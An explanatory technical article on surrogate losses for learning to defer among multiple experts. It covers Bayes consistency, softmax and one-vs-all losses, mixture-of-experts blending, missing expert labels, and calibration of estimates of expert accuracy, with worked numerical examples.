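# Surrogate losses and consistency guarantees for deferral among multiple experts

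## What problem do these losses solve, and why is a surrogate needed?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a classifier can pass a case to an expert. An ordinary classifier assigns every input, such as a chest X-ray or a social media post, to one of several classes. A classifier that can defer may instead leave the decision to a radiologist, a content moderator, or a larger and more expensive model. It must therefore learn how to classify, when to defer, and, if there are several experts, which one to choose.

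Deferral grew out of classification with a reject option, which C. K. Chow studied from 1957 on. In that setting, the classifier can abstain for a fixed penalty that doesn't depend on who takes over. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel took the human decision-maker's performance into account and called the framework learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave the first training loss for more than two classes that was proven to be minimized by the right decisions. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extended the theory from one expert to several.

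### The data and the deferral loss

The problem has $K$ classes and $J$ experts. Each training example consists of an input $x$, its true label $y$, and the experts' answers $m_1, \dots, m_J$, each of which is one of the $K$ classes. Training does not change the experts. An expert may know things that $x$ does not contain (a doctor may have met the patient), so the same expert can give different answers in two cases with identical $x$.

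The system has a classifier $h(x)$, which returns a class, and a rejector $r(x)$, which returns a number from 0 to $J$. If the number is 0, the classifier handles the case, and if it is $j \geq 1$, expert $j$ does. The rejector's only input is $x$. The training data include the experts' answers, but the system must decide who handles a new case before any expert has answered it, so it cannot base the choice on who turns out to be right.

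The deferral loss counts the mistake of whoever ends up deciding:

$$L(h,r;x,y,m)=\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[r(x)=j]\,\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only one of the $J+1$ terms can be nonzero for any case, so the loss is 0 or 1, and its average over the population is the error rate of the whole system.

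Consulting experts also takes time and money. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) therefore replaces $\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]$ with a general cost $c_j(x,y)$, bounded between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, this cost is a multiple of the expert's error plus a constant, which can represent a consultation fee or the computing bill of a large model. When the multiple is 1 and the constant is 0, the general loss becomes the error count above.

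### The best possible rule

If nothing restricts the functions $h$ and $r$, the best decision at one input does not depend on the decision at any other, and it is enough to look at a single $x$. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the probability that the true label is $k$ given $x$, and $\alpha_j(x)$ for the probability that expert $j$ is right on $x$. The system has $K+J$ options. Predicting class $k$ is wrong with probability $1-\eta_k(x)$, and sending the case to expert $j$ is wrong with probability $1-\alpha_j(x)$. The option with the smallest error is the one with the largest entry among all the $\eta$'s and $\alpha$'s:

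$$h^*(x)=\arg\max_k \eta_k(x),\qquad r^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \max_k\eta_k(x)>\max_j\alpha_j(x)\\ \arg\max_j\alpha_j(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the Bayes rule for deferral. Breaking ties either way gives the same error. With general costs, the rule compares the classifier's error $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$ with the smallest expected cost $\mathbb{E}[c_j(x,Y)\mid x]$ among the experts.

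A small example will serve throughout. There are three classes and two experts, and at some input $x$

$$\eta(x)=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1),\qquad \alpha(x)=(0.7,\,0.5).$$

Suppose the classifier's best guess for a case is class 1, which is wrong 40% of the time, while expert 1 is wrong 30% of the time and expert 2 is wrong half the time. Under the Bayes rule, the case goes to expert 1, who has the lowest error rate. If consulting expert 1 also carries a fee equivalent to 0.15 of an error, the expected loss from deferring to expert 1 rises to 0.45. This is more than the classifier's 0.40, so the classifier makes the prediction instead.

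Expert 2 neither helps nor hurts at this input. More generally, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts never makes the Bayes rule less accurate, because the maximum is over more options.

The rule compares the $K+J$ quantities as if they were on one scale, but they do not form a probability distribution. Class probabilities must sum to one, whereas each expert's accuracy can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the rest. The five numbers in the example add up to 2.2. In the ideal case, $h^*$ is exactly the classifier one would want with no experts, so the experts affect only who decides. This is no longer true for a model of limited capacity.

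### Why gradient descent fails on the deferral loss

In practice, a neural network produces one score for each class and one for each expert, and the system takes the option with the highest score. Suppose the scores at the example input are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5 for the classes and 0.9 and 0.3 for the experts. The system predicts class 1, which is the wrong choice. Raising expert 1's score by a little over 0.1 would correct this by making the system defer to expert 1. Gradient descent would not make this correction because it relies on the effect of very small changes, and moving the score from 0.9 to 0.91 changes neither the decision nor the loss. The slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined where a decision flips because the loss jumps there. Mozannar and Sontag note that the loss is also non-convex and computationally hard to minimise.

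A surrogate loss is a continuous function of the scores that is minimised in place of the original loss. Ordinary classification also uses surrogates. Networks are not trained on their raw error count but usually on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Moving from 0.9 to 0.91 changes such a loss slightly, which gives the optimiser a direction to follow. Many functions would provide a direction, but minimising most of them would not minimise the original loss.

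Bayes consistency is the standard test for this. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if, for every data distribution and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a $\delta>0$ such that any scoring function whose expected surrogate loss comes within $\delta$ of the lowest possible value has an expected deferral loss within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes rule's. "Lowest possible" refers to all measurable functions, which for practical purposes means any function whatever. That makes the property fairly easy to check, since one can again minimise at a single input and see whether the highest score belongs to the right option. (Several papers call this pointwise property "calibration" of the loss.)

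Consistency is a minimum requirement, and one of its limits is that the definition guarantees some $\delta$ exists without specifying its size. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, stresses that convergence could be arbitrarily slow, so a developer who has brought the surrogate close to its minimum on a finite sample cannot tell from consistency alone how close the system is to the Bayes rule. H-consistency bounds, a later type of guarantee, provide a rate for this convergence.

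Limited models are a more serious problem, because no real network can represent every measurable function. One Bayes-consistent procedure needs no new loss. It trains a classifier in the usual way, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers when the second model is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy case in which this can easily fail. The data fall into two groups, the expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the classifier and rejector can only draw straight boundaries. A classifier trained on all the data compromises between the groups and will probably separate the classes in neither. In the best pair, the classifier fits the smaller group, where the expert is weak, and the rejector sends the larger group to the expert. This pair is as accurate as the Bayes rule, but training the classifier without regard to the expert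 does not favor this solution. This is the main argument for training both parts together, though Bayes consistency does not guarantee that a joint surrogate finds the best pair either.

Training can also go wrong when the loss is consistent and the experts are good. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with a consistent multi-expert loss and added simulated experts one at a time, each with 85% accuracy on its own five dog breeds. Each addition made the pool of experts more capable, but the trained system became less accurate because its classifier got worse. Although the experts were artificial, the result shows that a loss with the right minimum can still be a poor one to train on.

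### Why deferral became an extra class

Early methods for the reject option trained two separate functions, a classifier with scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$ and a rejector with a real-valued output. The case is kept if the rejector's output is positive and rejected otherwise. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri found consistent surrogates of this form for two classes. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, analyzed the case of three or more classes.

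When rejection carries a fixed penalty $c$ below one half, the Bayes rule keeps a case if the top class probability exceeds $1-c$, regardless of the other class probabilities. When the top probability is exactly $1-c$, the trained rejector should therefore output zero however the remaining probability $c$ is distributed. With two classes, the remainder all falls on the other class, but with three it may fall on a single class or be spread over two, and the natural surrogates give different rejector outputs in these two situations.

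The exponential versions that Ni and colleagues analysed make this concrete. They contain two positive constants, and the ratio of these constants determines where the rejector draws its border. If the remainder falls on one class, the border is correct when the ratio equals

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1-c}{c}},$$

and if the remainder spreads evenly over the other classes, the ratio has to be

$$(K-2)+2\sqrt{(K-1)\tfrac{1-c}{c}}.$$

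For $K=2$ the two expressions are equal. For $K=3$ and $c=0.2$ they are 4 and about 6.7, so no single ratio can equal both. The resulting classifier is fine, but the rejector is wrong on some inputs even with unlimited data. Logistic versions fail in the same way.

Ni and colleagues said that they had not ruled out every surrogate with a separate rejector, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) later constructed consistent ones for any number of classes in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*. None was known in 2020, and Mozannar and Sontag avoided the problem by dropping the separate rejector.

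### The softmax loss for one expert

Their system treats "defer" as one more class, written $\bot$, with a score $g_\bot$ alongside $g_1,\dots,g_K$. It defers when $g_\bot$ is at least as high as the highest class score. An existing network needs only one additional output and a new loss.

Mozannar and Sontag reached the loss through cost-sensitive learning, in which every possible prediction has its own cost. The derivation by Mao, Mohri and Zhong is shorter. Let $f(x)$ be the highest-scoring of the $K+1$ options and $c(x,y)$ the cost of the single expert. The deferral loss is then equal to

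$$\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]+(1-c(x,y))\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq\bot]-(1-c(x,y)).$$

One can check the three cases by hand: a correct prediction gives 0, a wrong one gives 1, and deferral gives $c(x,y)$. The last term does not depend on the decision, so it drops out of the minimisation. What remains is a pair of ordinary classification errors over $K+1$ options, one with $y$ as the right answer and one, with weight $1-c(x,y)$, with $\bot$ as the right answer. Replacing each error by cross-entropy, and setting the cost to the expert's error, gives the softmax loss:

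$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\bot(x),\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{\exp g_i(x)}{\sum_{i'}\exp g_{i'}(x)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all $K+1$ options. The loss is plain cross-entropy on the true label when the expert is wrong. When the expert is right, the two terms trade off, because the $p_i$ sum to one and a higher $p_y$ leaves less for $p_\bot$.

The loss is convex in the scores, and its consistency takes only a few lines to prove. Averaged over labels and expert answers at one input, it becomes

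$$-\sum_k\eta_k(x)\log p_k(x)-\alpha(x)\log p_\bot(x).$$

The weights sum to $1+\alpha(x)$, and an expression of this form is smallest when the $p$'s are proportional to the weights:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\eta_k(x)}{1+\alpha(x)},\qquad p_\bot(x)=\frac{\alpha(x)}{1+\alpha(x)}$$

All the options have the same denominator, so their ranking matches the Bayes rule's. In the running example with expert 1 alone, the minimising values are 0.353, 0.176 and 0.059 for the classes and 0.412 for deferral, so the system correctly defers.

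Mozannar and Sontag also proposed a variant with an adjustable weight on the classifier's term for cases that the expert gets right. A weight below 1 reduces the influence of those cases on the classifier's training. Tuning this weight improved their results, even though the consistency proof covers only a weight of 1. A consistent loss therefore may not perform best on a finite dataset, and a practitioner may reasonably give up some consistency for better performance.

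### The one-vs-all loss for one expert

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, kept the same $K+1$ scores and the same decision rule and changed how the loss combines the scores. They wanted a system that also reports a sound probability that the expert is right, which they found the softmax loss did not deliver. Their loss treats every option as its own yes-or-no question. It takes a binary loss $\phi$, such as the logistic loss $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is small when $z$ is large and positive:

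$$L_{\text{OvA}}=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\phi(g_\bot)+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\phi(-g_\bot)$$

The first two terms push the true class's score up and all other class scores down. The last two push the deferral score up if the expert was right and down if not. No shared denominator ties the scores together, so each one solves a separate problem. At one input the average loss in $g_k$ is $\eta_k\phi(g_k)+(1-\eta_k)\phi(-g_k)$, and with the logistic loss the minimum is at the score for which

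$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_k}}=\eta_k(x).$$

By the same argument, $1/(1+e^{-g_\bot})$ equals $\alpha(x)$. The function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ is increasing, so the option with the highest score is again the one the Bayes rule selects. Verma and Nalisnick prove consistency for a wider family of binary losses whose minimiser determines the underlying probability. Like the softmax proof, this one assumes that the scores can be any measurable functions.

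For the running example with expert 1, the minimising scores are about 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20 for the classes and 0.85 for deferral. These convert back to the original values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7, whereas the softmax loss returns those values divided by 1.7. On hate speech detection, galaxy classification and skin lesion diagnosis, Verma and Nalisnick found that their system was at least competitive with the softmax system in accuracy. They warn that one-vs-all training may work poorly when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

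## How were the softmax and one-vs-all losses extended from one expert to several?

The softmax and one-vs-all losses extend to several experts by giving each expert its own score, and both remain Bayes consistent. With one expert, the system only decides whether to defer, but with several it must also choose which expert gets the case, and one loss has to train both decisions. An early, less direct method combined the answers of the classifier and the experts into one prediction, but its loss is not Bayes consistent.

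### Blending the answers

*Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022) adapted the mixture of experts, a 1991 design that trains several networks together with a gating network that divides the inputs among them. In the adapted version, the experts are people whose answers do not change, so training updates only the classifier and the gating network.

The gating network has $J+1$ outputs. A softmax turns them into weights $w_0(x),\dots,w_J(x)$ that sum to one, with $w_0$ belonging to the classifier. The classifier has its own softmax over the $K$ classes, and $q_k(x)$ will stand for its probability of class $k$. An expert's answer counts as a probability of 1 on the class that the expert named. The team's probability for the true label is the weighted average of these, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

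$$L_{\text{mix}}=-\log\Big(w_0(x)\,q_y(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\Big)$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the classifier, 0.3 for expert 1 and 0.2 for expert 2, and the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.4. If only expert 1 is right, the team's probability for the true class is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If both experts are wrong, the probability is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. The classifier's gradient is proportional to its share of the team's probability, so the classifier learns mainly from the cases that trusted experts get wrong. Its share is 40% when only expert 1 is right and 100% when both experts are wrong.

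At test time there are no expert answers to combine, so the system gives the case to whoever has the largest weight and uses only that answer.

Hemmer and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays that radiologists had read for airspace opacity, a yes-or-no finding. In one team of a classifier and two radiologists, the classifier was right on 97.7% of the cases it kept, while the first radiologist was right on 78.9% of those cases and the second on 96.4%. On the cases that went to the first radiologist, the classifier would have been right only 31.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Across four such teams, accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher than that of the better radiologist.

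### Why the blend can choose the wrong member

The training loss evaluates a weighted blend of the members, but the deployed system relies on only one of them. A small example is enough to show that the best blend does not always give the most weight to the most accurate member.

Take an input with two classes, $\eta=(0.6,\,0.4)$, and one expert who is right 70% of the time whichever label is true. The classifier's best guess is wrong 40% of the time and the expert 30%, so the Bayes rule defers. Write $a=w_0q_1$ and $b=w_0q_2$, which makes the expert's weight $1-a-b$. If the label is 1 and the expert is right, which has probability 0.42, the team's probability for the true label is $(1-a-b)+a=1-b$. If the label is 1 and the expert is wrong, it is $a$. Doing the same for label 2 gives the expected loss:

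$$-0.42\log(1-b)-0.18\log a-0.28\log(1-a)-0.12\log b$$

The terms in $a$ and $b$ separate, and the minimum is at $a=0.18/0.46\approx0.39$ and $b=0.12/0.54\approx0.22$. The classifier's weight is $a+b\approx0.61$ and the expert's is about 0.39, so the system keeps a case it should defer. This is the exact minimum of the expected loss, so more data or a larger network would not correct it.

The mistake comes from the logarithm in the loss. An expert who is wrong contributes nothing to the probability of the true label, so all of that probability comes from the classifier. If the classifier's weight were close to zero, the loss would be very large whenever the expert was wrong. Some of the classifier's weight is there only to limit this loss, but the test-time rule treats it as a sign of accuracy. In this example, the expert has to be right about 76% of the time before the mixture defers, although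 60% would be enough. The same effect appears in the running example. With expert 1 alone, and the same 70% accuracy on every label, the best weights are about 0.54 for the classifier and 0.46 for the expert.

Verma and colleagues reported that the mixture loss is inconsistent, but their printed proof is flawed. They consider an expert who is always right and a classifier with slightly more than half the weight, and claim that the loss of this system can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. One step applies the inequality $\log z\le z-1$ in the wrong direction. The proof also lets the label probabilities change with the tolerance $\delta$, whereas the definition of consistency fixes the distribution first. With a perfect expert and two possible labels, the mixture loss approaches its minimum only as the expert's weight approaches one, so the system correctly defers. Their conclusion is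 still correct, because the failure does occur with an imperfect expert like the one above.

Mozannar and Sontag had already proved a similar result for a different mixture with one expert, in which the weights are outside the logarithm. That loss averages the classifier's cross-entropy and the expert's error rate. Minimizing it makes the system defer when the expert's error rate is below the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The system should instead defer when the expert's error rate is below the classifier's. In the running example, the entropy is 0.90. If expert 2 were the only expert, the system would defer, although expert 2's error rate is 0.5 and the classifier's is only 0.4. This mixture therefore defers too readily in the example, which is the opposite of the problem with Hemmer and colleagues' mixture.

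An inconsistent loss can still produce a useful system, as the X-ray results suggest. Verma and colleagues compared the mixture with their two consistent losses and found that all three had similar accuracy on hate speech detection, but the one-vs-all loss did better on skin lesions and galaxies.

### The additive softmax loss

Verma and colleagues returned to the idea of treating deferral as an extra class and added one such class for each expert. The network has $K+J$ scores, $g_1,\dots,g_K$ for the classes and $g_{\bot,1},\dots,g_{\bot,J}$ for the experts, and the option with the highest score wins. A single softmax covers all of them:

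$$L_{\text{add}}=-\log p_y(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\,\log p_{\bot,j}(x),\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{\exp g_i(x)}{\sum_{i'}\exp g_{i'}(x)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the $K+J$ options. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the true class, and each expert who is right adds another term. If two experts are right, the true class and both experts compete for the same total probability of one.

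This form follows from the loss that Mozannar and Sontag proposed for cost-sensitive learning, where each option $i$ has a cost $c_i$:

$$-\sum_i\Big(\max_{i'}c_{i'}-c_i\Big)\log p_i(x)$$

In the deferral problem, the true class has cost 0 and every other class has cost 1. An expert has cost 0 when right and 1 when wrong. Since the largest cost is 1, the weight $\max_{i'} c_{i'}-c_i$ equals 1 for the true class and each correct expert, and 0 for every other class and expert. Substituting these weights into the sum gives $L_{\text{add}}$.

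Mao and colleagues arrived at the same loss by rewriting the deferral loss itself, as in the case of one expert. With $f(x)$ again the highest-scoring option and $c_j(x,y)$ the cost of expert $j$, the deferral loss equals

$$\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j(x,y))\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq\bot_j]-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j(x,y)).$$

For example, if the system defers to expert 1, the first term is 1 and the two sums differ only in the term for expert 1, which leaves $1-(1-c_1)=c_1$. Dropping the last sum and replacing each remaining error with cross-entropy, as before, gives the additive softmax loss when the cost is the expert's error. For general costs, it gives a version of that loss with weights $1-c_j(x,y)$. Mao and colleagues also allow multi-class losses other than cross-entropy.

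In the general version, the costs must not exceed 1. If the cost of deferring to a wrong expert were 1 for the error plus a consultation fee, the weight $1-c_j$ would be negative, and the loss could fall without limit as $p_{\bot,j}$ approached zero. The error cost and the fee must therefore add up to at most 1, which may mean scaling down all the costs in the problem, including that of a classifier error.

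### Why the additive softmax loss is consistent

The proof works at a single input $x$ and averages the loss over the labels and answers that can occur there. The true label is $k$ with probability $\eta_k(x)$, so the first term averages to $-\sum_k\eta_k(x)\log p_k(x)$. The term for expert $j$ is present exactly when that expert is right. Its average weight is

$$\sum_k\eta_k(x)\,P(m_j=k\mid x,\,y=k)=\alpha_j(x).$$

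The conditional risk, meaning the expected loss at $x$, is therefore

$$C(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k(x)\log p_k(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_j(x)\log p_{\bot,j}(x).$$

The weights add up to $S(x)=1+\sum_j\alpha_j(x)$. Dividing them by $S(x)$ turns them into a probability distribution over the $K+J$ options, and $C(x)/S(x)$ is the cross-entropy between that distribution and the softmax outputs. A cross-entropy has two parts. One is the entropy of the first distribution, which the network cannot influence, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The minimum is therefore at

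$$p_k(x)=\frac{\eta_k(x)}{1+\sum_{j'}\alpha_{j'}(x)},\qquad p_{\bot,j}(x)=\frac{\alpha_j(x)}{1+\sum_{j'}\alpha_{j'}(x)}.$$

(If some weight is zero, the outputs can approach these values without reaching them.) All the options have the same divisor, so the option with the largest $\eta$ or $\alpha$ has the highest score, and the Bayes rule picks the same option.

In the running example, the two expert accuracies are 0.7 and 0.5, so the divisor is 2.2. The best softmax outputs are 0.273, 0.136 and 0.045 for the classes and 0.318 and 0.227 for the experts. Expert 1 has the largest output, so it gets the case.

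The decision does not depend on the sum of the experts' outputs, which is 0.545 here. With three experts, each right half the time, the divisor would be 2.5, class 1 would have an output of 0.24, and each expert would have 0.20. The experts would account for 60% of the total, but the system would still keep the case. This is correct because the system can defer to only one expert, and each is less reliable than the classifier.

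Verma and colleagues state in their proof that the experts' answers are independent of one another. The calculation does not need this. The loss is a sum in which each term involves one expert, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however strongly the experts' mistakes coincide. (Their appendix also prints the divisor as $1-\sum_j\alpha_j$. With the accuracies above that would be −0.2, and the main text has the correct plus sign.)

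The proof does assume, like the one for a single expert, that the scores can be any measurable functions.

### The one-vs-all loss

The second loss keeps the same $K+J$ scores and the same decision rule, and asks a separate yes-or-no question about every option. With a binary loss $\phi$ such as the logistic loss, it is

$$L_{\text{OvA}}=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\,\phi(g_{\bot,j})+\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]\,\phi(-g_{\bot,j})\Big)$$

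The one-vs-all loss keeps the same class terms as with one expert and adds a binary loss for each expert. The softmax loss has no term for a wrong expert, so that expert's score falls only because the scores of the correct options rise relative to it.

Verma and colleagues prove consistency using error-correcting output codes, a general technique for reducing a multiclass problem to several binary ones. The technique assigns each outcome a string of plus and minus signs and trains one binary classifier per position. Here the string has $K+J$ positions, one for each class and each expert, with a plus for the true class and for every correct expert. With three classes and two experts, if the label is class 1 and only expert 1 is correct, the string is $(+,-,-,+,-)$.

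At one input, position $k$ has a plus with probability $\eta_k(x)$, and the position of expert $j$ has a plus with probability $\alpha_j(x)$. The conditional risk is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\eta_k\phi(g_k)+(1-\eta_k)\phi(-g_k)\Big]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\alpha_j\phi(g_{\bot,j})+(1-\alpha_j)\phi(-g_{\bot,j})\Big].$$

Each score appears in one bracket only, so minimising the whole means solving $K+J$ independent binary problems.

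The remaining step depends on $\phi$. The theorem asks for a strictly proper composite loss with a continuous inverse link. In plain terms, if the answer is yes with probability $u$, the average loss $u\phi(z)+(1-u)\phi(-z)$ must have a single best score $z=\gamma(u)$. The function $\gamma$, called the link, must be strictly increasing, so that a higher probability always gives a higher score and one can convert the score back into the probability. The logistic loss qualifies, with

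$$\gamma(u)=\log\frac{u}{1-u},\qquad \gamma^{-1}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The exponential loss $e^{-z}$ also qualifies, since its best score is half the logistic one.

The hinge loss $\max(0,1-z)$, familiar from support vector machines, can lose the comparison between options because its best score is 1 for every $u$ strictly between one half and 1. In the running example, class 1 has probability 0.6 and expert 1 has accuracy 0.7, so both would get a score of 1. The system would answer each binary question correctly but could choose either option, even though expert 1 is more likely to be right.

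With the logistic loss, the best scores for the classes and expert 1 are the same as with one expert, and the best score for expert 2 is 0. The sigmoid function $\gamma^{-1}$ converts all five scores back to the original $\eta$'s and $\alpha$'s, and expert 1 again has the largest value.

This argument gives the right scores at each input. To prove consistency from there, Verma and colleagues assume minimizability, which means that the lowest expected loss one model can reach equals the average, over inputs, of the lowest loss possible at each input. As with the softmax loss, this assumption holds for the class of all measurable functions but can fail for a restricted class.

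### What the scores share

Adding an expert changes every optimal output under the softmax loss but leaves the existing ones unchanged under the one-vs-all loss. The table shows this for the running example, first with expert 1 alone and then with both experts.

| Option | True probability | Softmax, expert 1 only | Softmax, both experts | One-vs-all, with or without expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
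| Class 1 | 0.6 | 0.353 | 0.273 | 0.6 |
| Class 2 | 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.136 | 0.3 |
| Class 3 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| Expert 1 | 0.7 | 0.412 | 0.318 | 0.7 |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | – | 0.227 | 0.5 |

The softmax outputs still rank the options correctly, but calculating an expert's accuracy from them also requires the other experts' outputs.

The coupling also affects training. Let $t_i$ be 1 if option $i$ is the true class or a correct expert, and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ be the number of correct experts in a given case. The slopes of the two losses with respect to the score $g_i$ are

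$$\text{softmax: }(1+n)\,p_i-t_i,\qquad \text{one-vs-all (logistic): }\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_i}}-t_i.$$

A negative slope means that gradient descent raises the score. The earlier example of why gradient descent fails on the deferral loss used scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5 for the classes and 0.9 and 0.3 for the experts. These scores give class 1 a softmax output of 0.325. If class 1 is the true label, the slope of the softmax loss for class 1 is −0.67 when neither expert is right, −0.35 when only expert 1 is right, and −0.02 when both are right. When both are right, gradient descent therefore barely raises the score of the true class. Under the one-vs-all loss, the slope is −0.27 in all three situations.

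For a single case, the softmax loss is lowest when the true class and the $n$ correct experts each have an output of $1/(1+n)$. This is one reason accuracy can fall as experts are added, although the consistency proof shows that it does not affect the ranking at the minimum.

The one-vs-all loss also separates the scores only partly. They do not interact in the formula, but they normally come from one network with shared hidden layers, so a change that improves one score can worsen another. How much this matters probably depends on the network. With the softmax loss and one expert, Mozannar and Sontag tried a separate network for the deferral score on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found identical results.

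The softmax loss is convex in the scores. The one-vs-all loss is too if $\phi$ is convex, as the logistic and exponential losses are, but a strictly proper composite $\phi$ need not be convex. The mixture loss of Hemmer and colleagues is not convex in its scores. Convexity makes the consistency proofs easier, because any point where the gradient is zero is a minimum. Training a neural network is still not a convex problem, because the scores are complicated functions of the network's weights.

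Neither loss limits how many cases one expert receives. If one doctor is the best choice for most patients, the highest-score rule sends most of them to that doctor. Enforcing a workload limit requires a different assignment rule. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), for example, includes experiments in which the classifier and nine simulated experts each receive a tenth of the test cases.

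### Training with missing expert answers

As written, both consistent losses require a record of whether each of the $J$ experts was right on every training case, as does the mixture loss. Which wrong answer an expert gave does not matter, but someone still has to collect $J$ answers per case, and Hemmer and colleagues list this labelling effort as a limitation of their method. Three radiologists from a pool of 22 had read each of their X-ray images. Some pairs of radiologists had more than 800 images in common, but no three shared enough images to add a third radiologist to the team.

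Leaving out the terms for missing expert answers affects the two consistent losses differently. Suppose that whether an expert answered depends only on $x$ and chance. In the one-vs-all loss, the omission then multiplies that expert's whole bracket in the conditional risk by a constant, which doesn't change the best score. Each expert's score can therefore be learned from the cases that expert answered, although fewer answers make the estimate noisier.

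In the softmax loss, omitting an expert's term has the same effect as counting a wrong answer. If expert 1 in the running example had answered only half of the cases, the weight on that expert's term would drop from 0.7 to 0.35. Class 1, with 0.6, would then have the highest score, and the system would keep a case it should defer. Dividing each expert's term by the share of cases the expert answered would restore the right weight, but that share may vary with $x$, and the developer would have to estimate it.

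Another option is to predict the missing expert labels. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with one simulated expert, which was based on crowdworkers' recorded answers and was right about 95% of the time. They had expert answers for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether the expert would be wrong, used its predictions as labels for the 50,000, and then trained the deferral system on both sets with the softmax loss. The system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for training the classifier and the model of the expert separately. With several experts, the same approach would need to predict whether each one is correct, and under the softmax loss a mistake in one expert's predicted labels would also change the optimal outputs for all the other options.

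## Can the learned scores be read as the probability that an expert is right?

One-vs-all scores can be converted directly into the probability that each expert is right, but additive softmax scores can be converted only through a formula that can return values above 1. A case can still go to the right expert with either set of scores, because the decision depends only on which option ranks highest, but the probability matters to people who have to act on that decision.

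An estimate of the probability that an expert is right helps people decide how to use the expert's answer. Suppose a system sends a scan to a radiologist. If the radiologist is right on 95% of such scans, the treating doctor may act on the reading, but at 55% the doctor would probably want a second opinion. The system could defer in either case, since the classifier may be even less accurate, so the doctor can't infer the radiologist's accuracy from the deferral alone. The estimate is also useful if an expert starts to charge a fee after training. The developer can convert the fee to an equivalent error rate and subtract it from that expert's estimated accuracy instead of retraining the system. Verma and colleagues also use the estimates to choose a small set of experts to consult instead of a single one, through conformal inference.

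### What calibration means

Write $\hat\alpha_j(x)$ for the system's estimate of expert $j$'s accuracy. The estimate is calibrated if, for every value $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(m_j=y \mid \hat\alpha_j(x)=c\big)=c.$$

If the system gives an estimate of 0.7 on a thousand cases, the expert should be right on about 700 of them. The expected calibration error is the average distance from this ideal:

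$$\text{ECE}_j=\mathbb{E}\,\Big|P\big(m_j=y\mid\hat\alpha_j(x)\big)-\hat\alpha_j(x)\Big|$$

Few cases in a test set have exactly the same estimate, so researchers group cases with similar estimates into bins. In each bin, they measure the gap between the average estimate and the share of cases that the expert got right. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose 600 cases have an average estimate of 0.80 and the expert is right on 75% of them, while 400 cases have an average estimate of 0.50 and the expert is right on 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

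A calibrated estimate can still be useless for deferral. If an expert is right 90% of the time on half of the cases and 50% of the time on the other half, a system that always estimates 0.7 has zero calibration error, but its estimates don't show which half to send to the expert. A system whose estimates are all far too high may still rank the options correctly.

The classifier's own probabilities need calibrating too, but Verma and colleagues leave them aside because standard corrections after training can improve them.

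### Recovering an accuracy from the softmax

At the minimum of the additive softmax loss, expert $j$'s output is $\alpha_j$ divided by $1+\sum_{j'}\alpha_{j'}$. The class outputs add up to 1 divided by the same number. Dividing the expert's output by the total for the classes therefore cancels the divisor:

$$\hat\alpha_j(x)=\frac{p_{\perp,j}(x)}{1-\sum_{j'=1}^{J}p_{\perp,j'}(x)}$$

In the running example, the optimal expert outputs are 0.318 and 0.227, which leaves 0.455 for the classes. The formula returns the true accuracies, 0.7 and 0.5.

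A trained network only comes near the minimum. Suppose it outputs 0.45 and 0.25 for the two experts, which leaves 0.30 for the classes. The estimated probabilities that the experts are right are then 1.5 and 0.83. The system still makes the right decision because expert 1 has the highest output, but 1.5 is not a valid probability.

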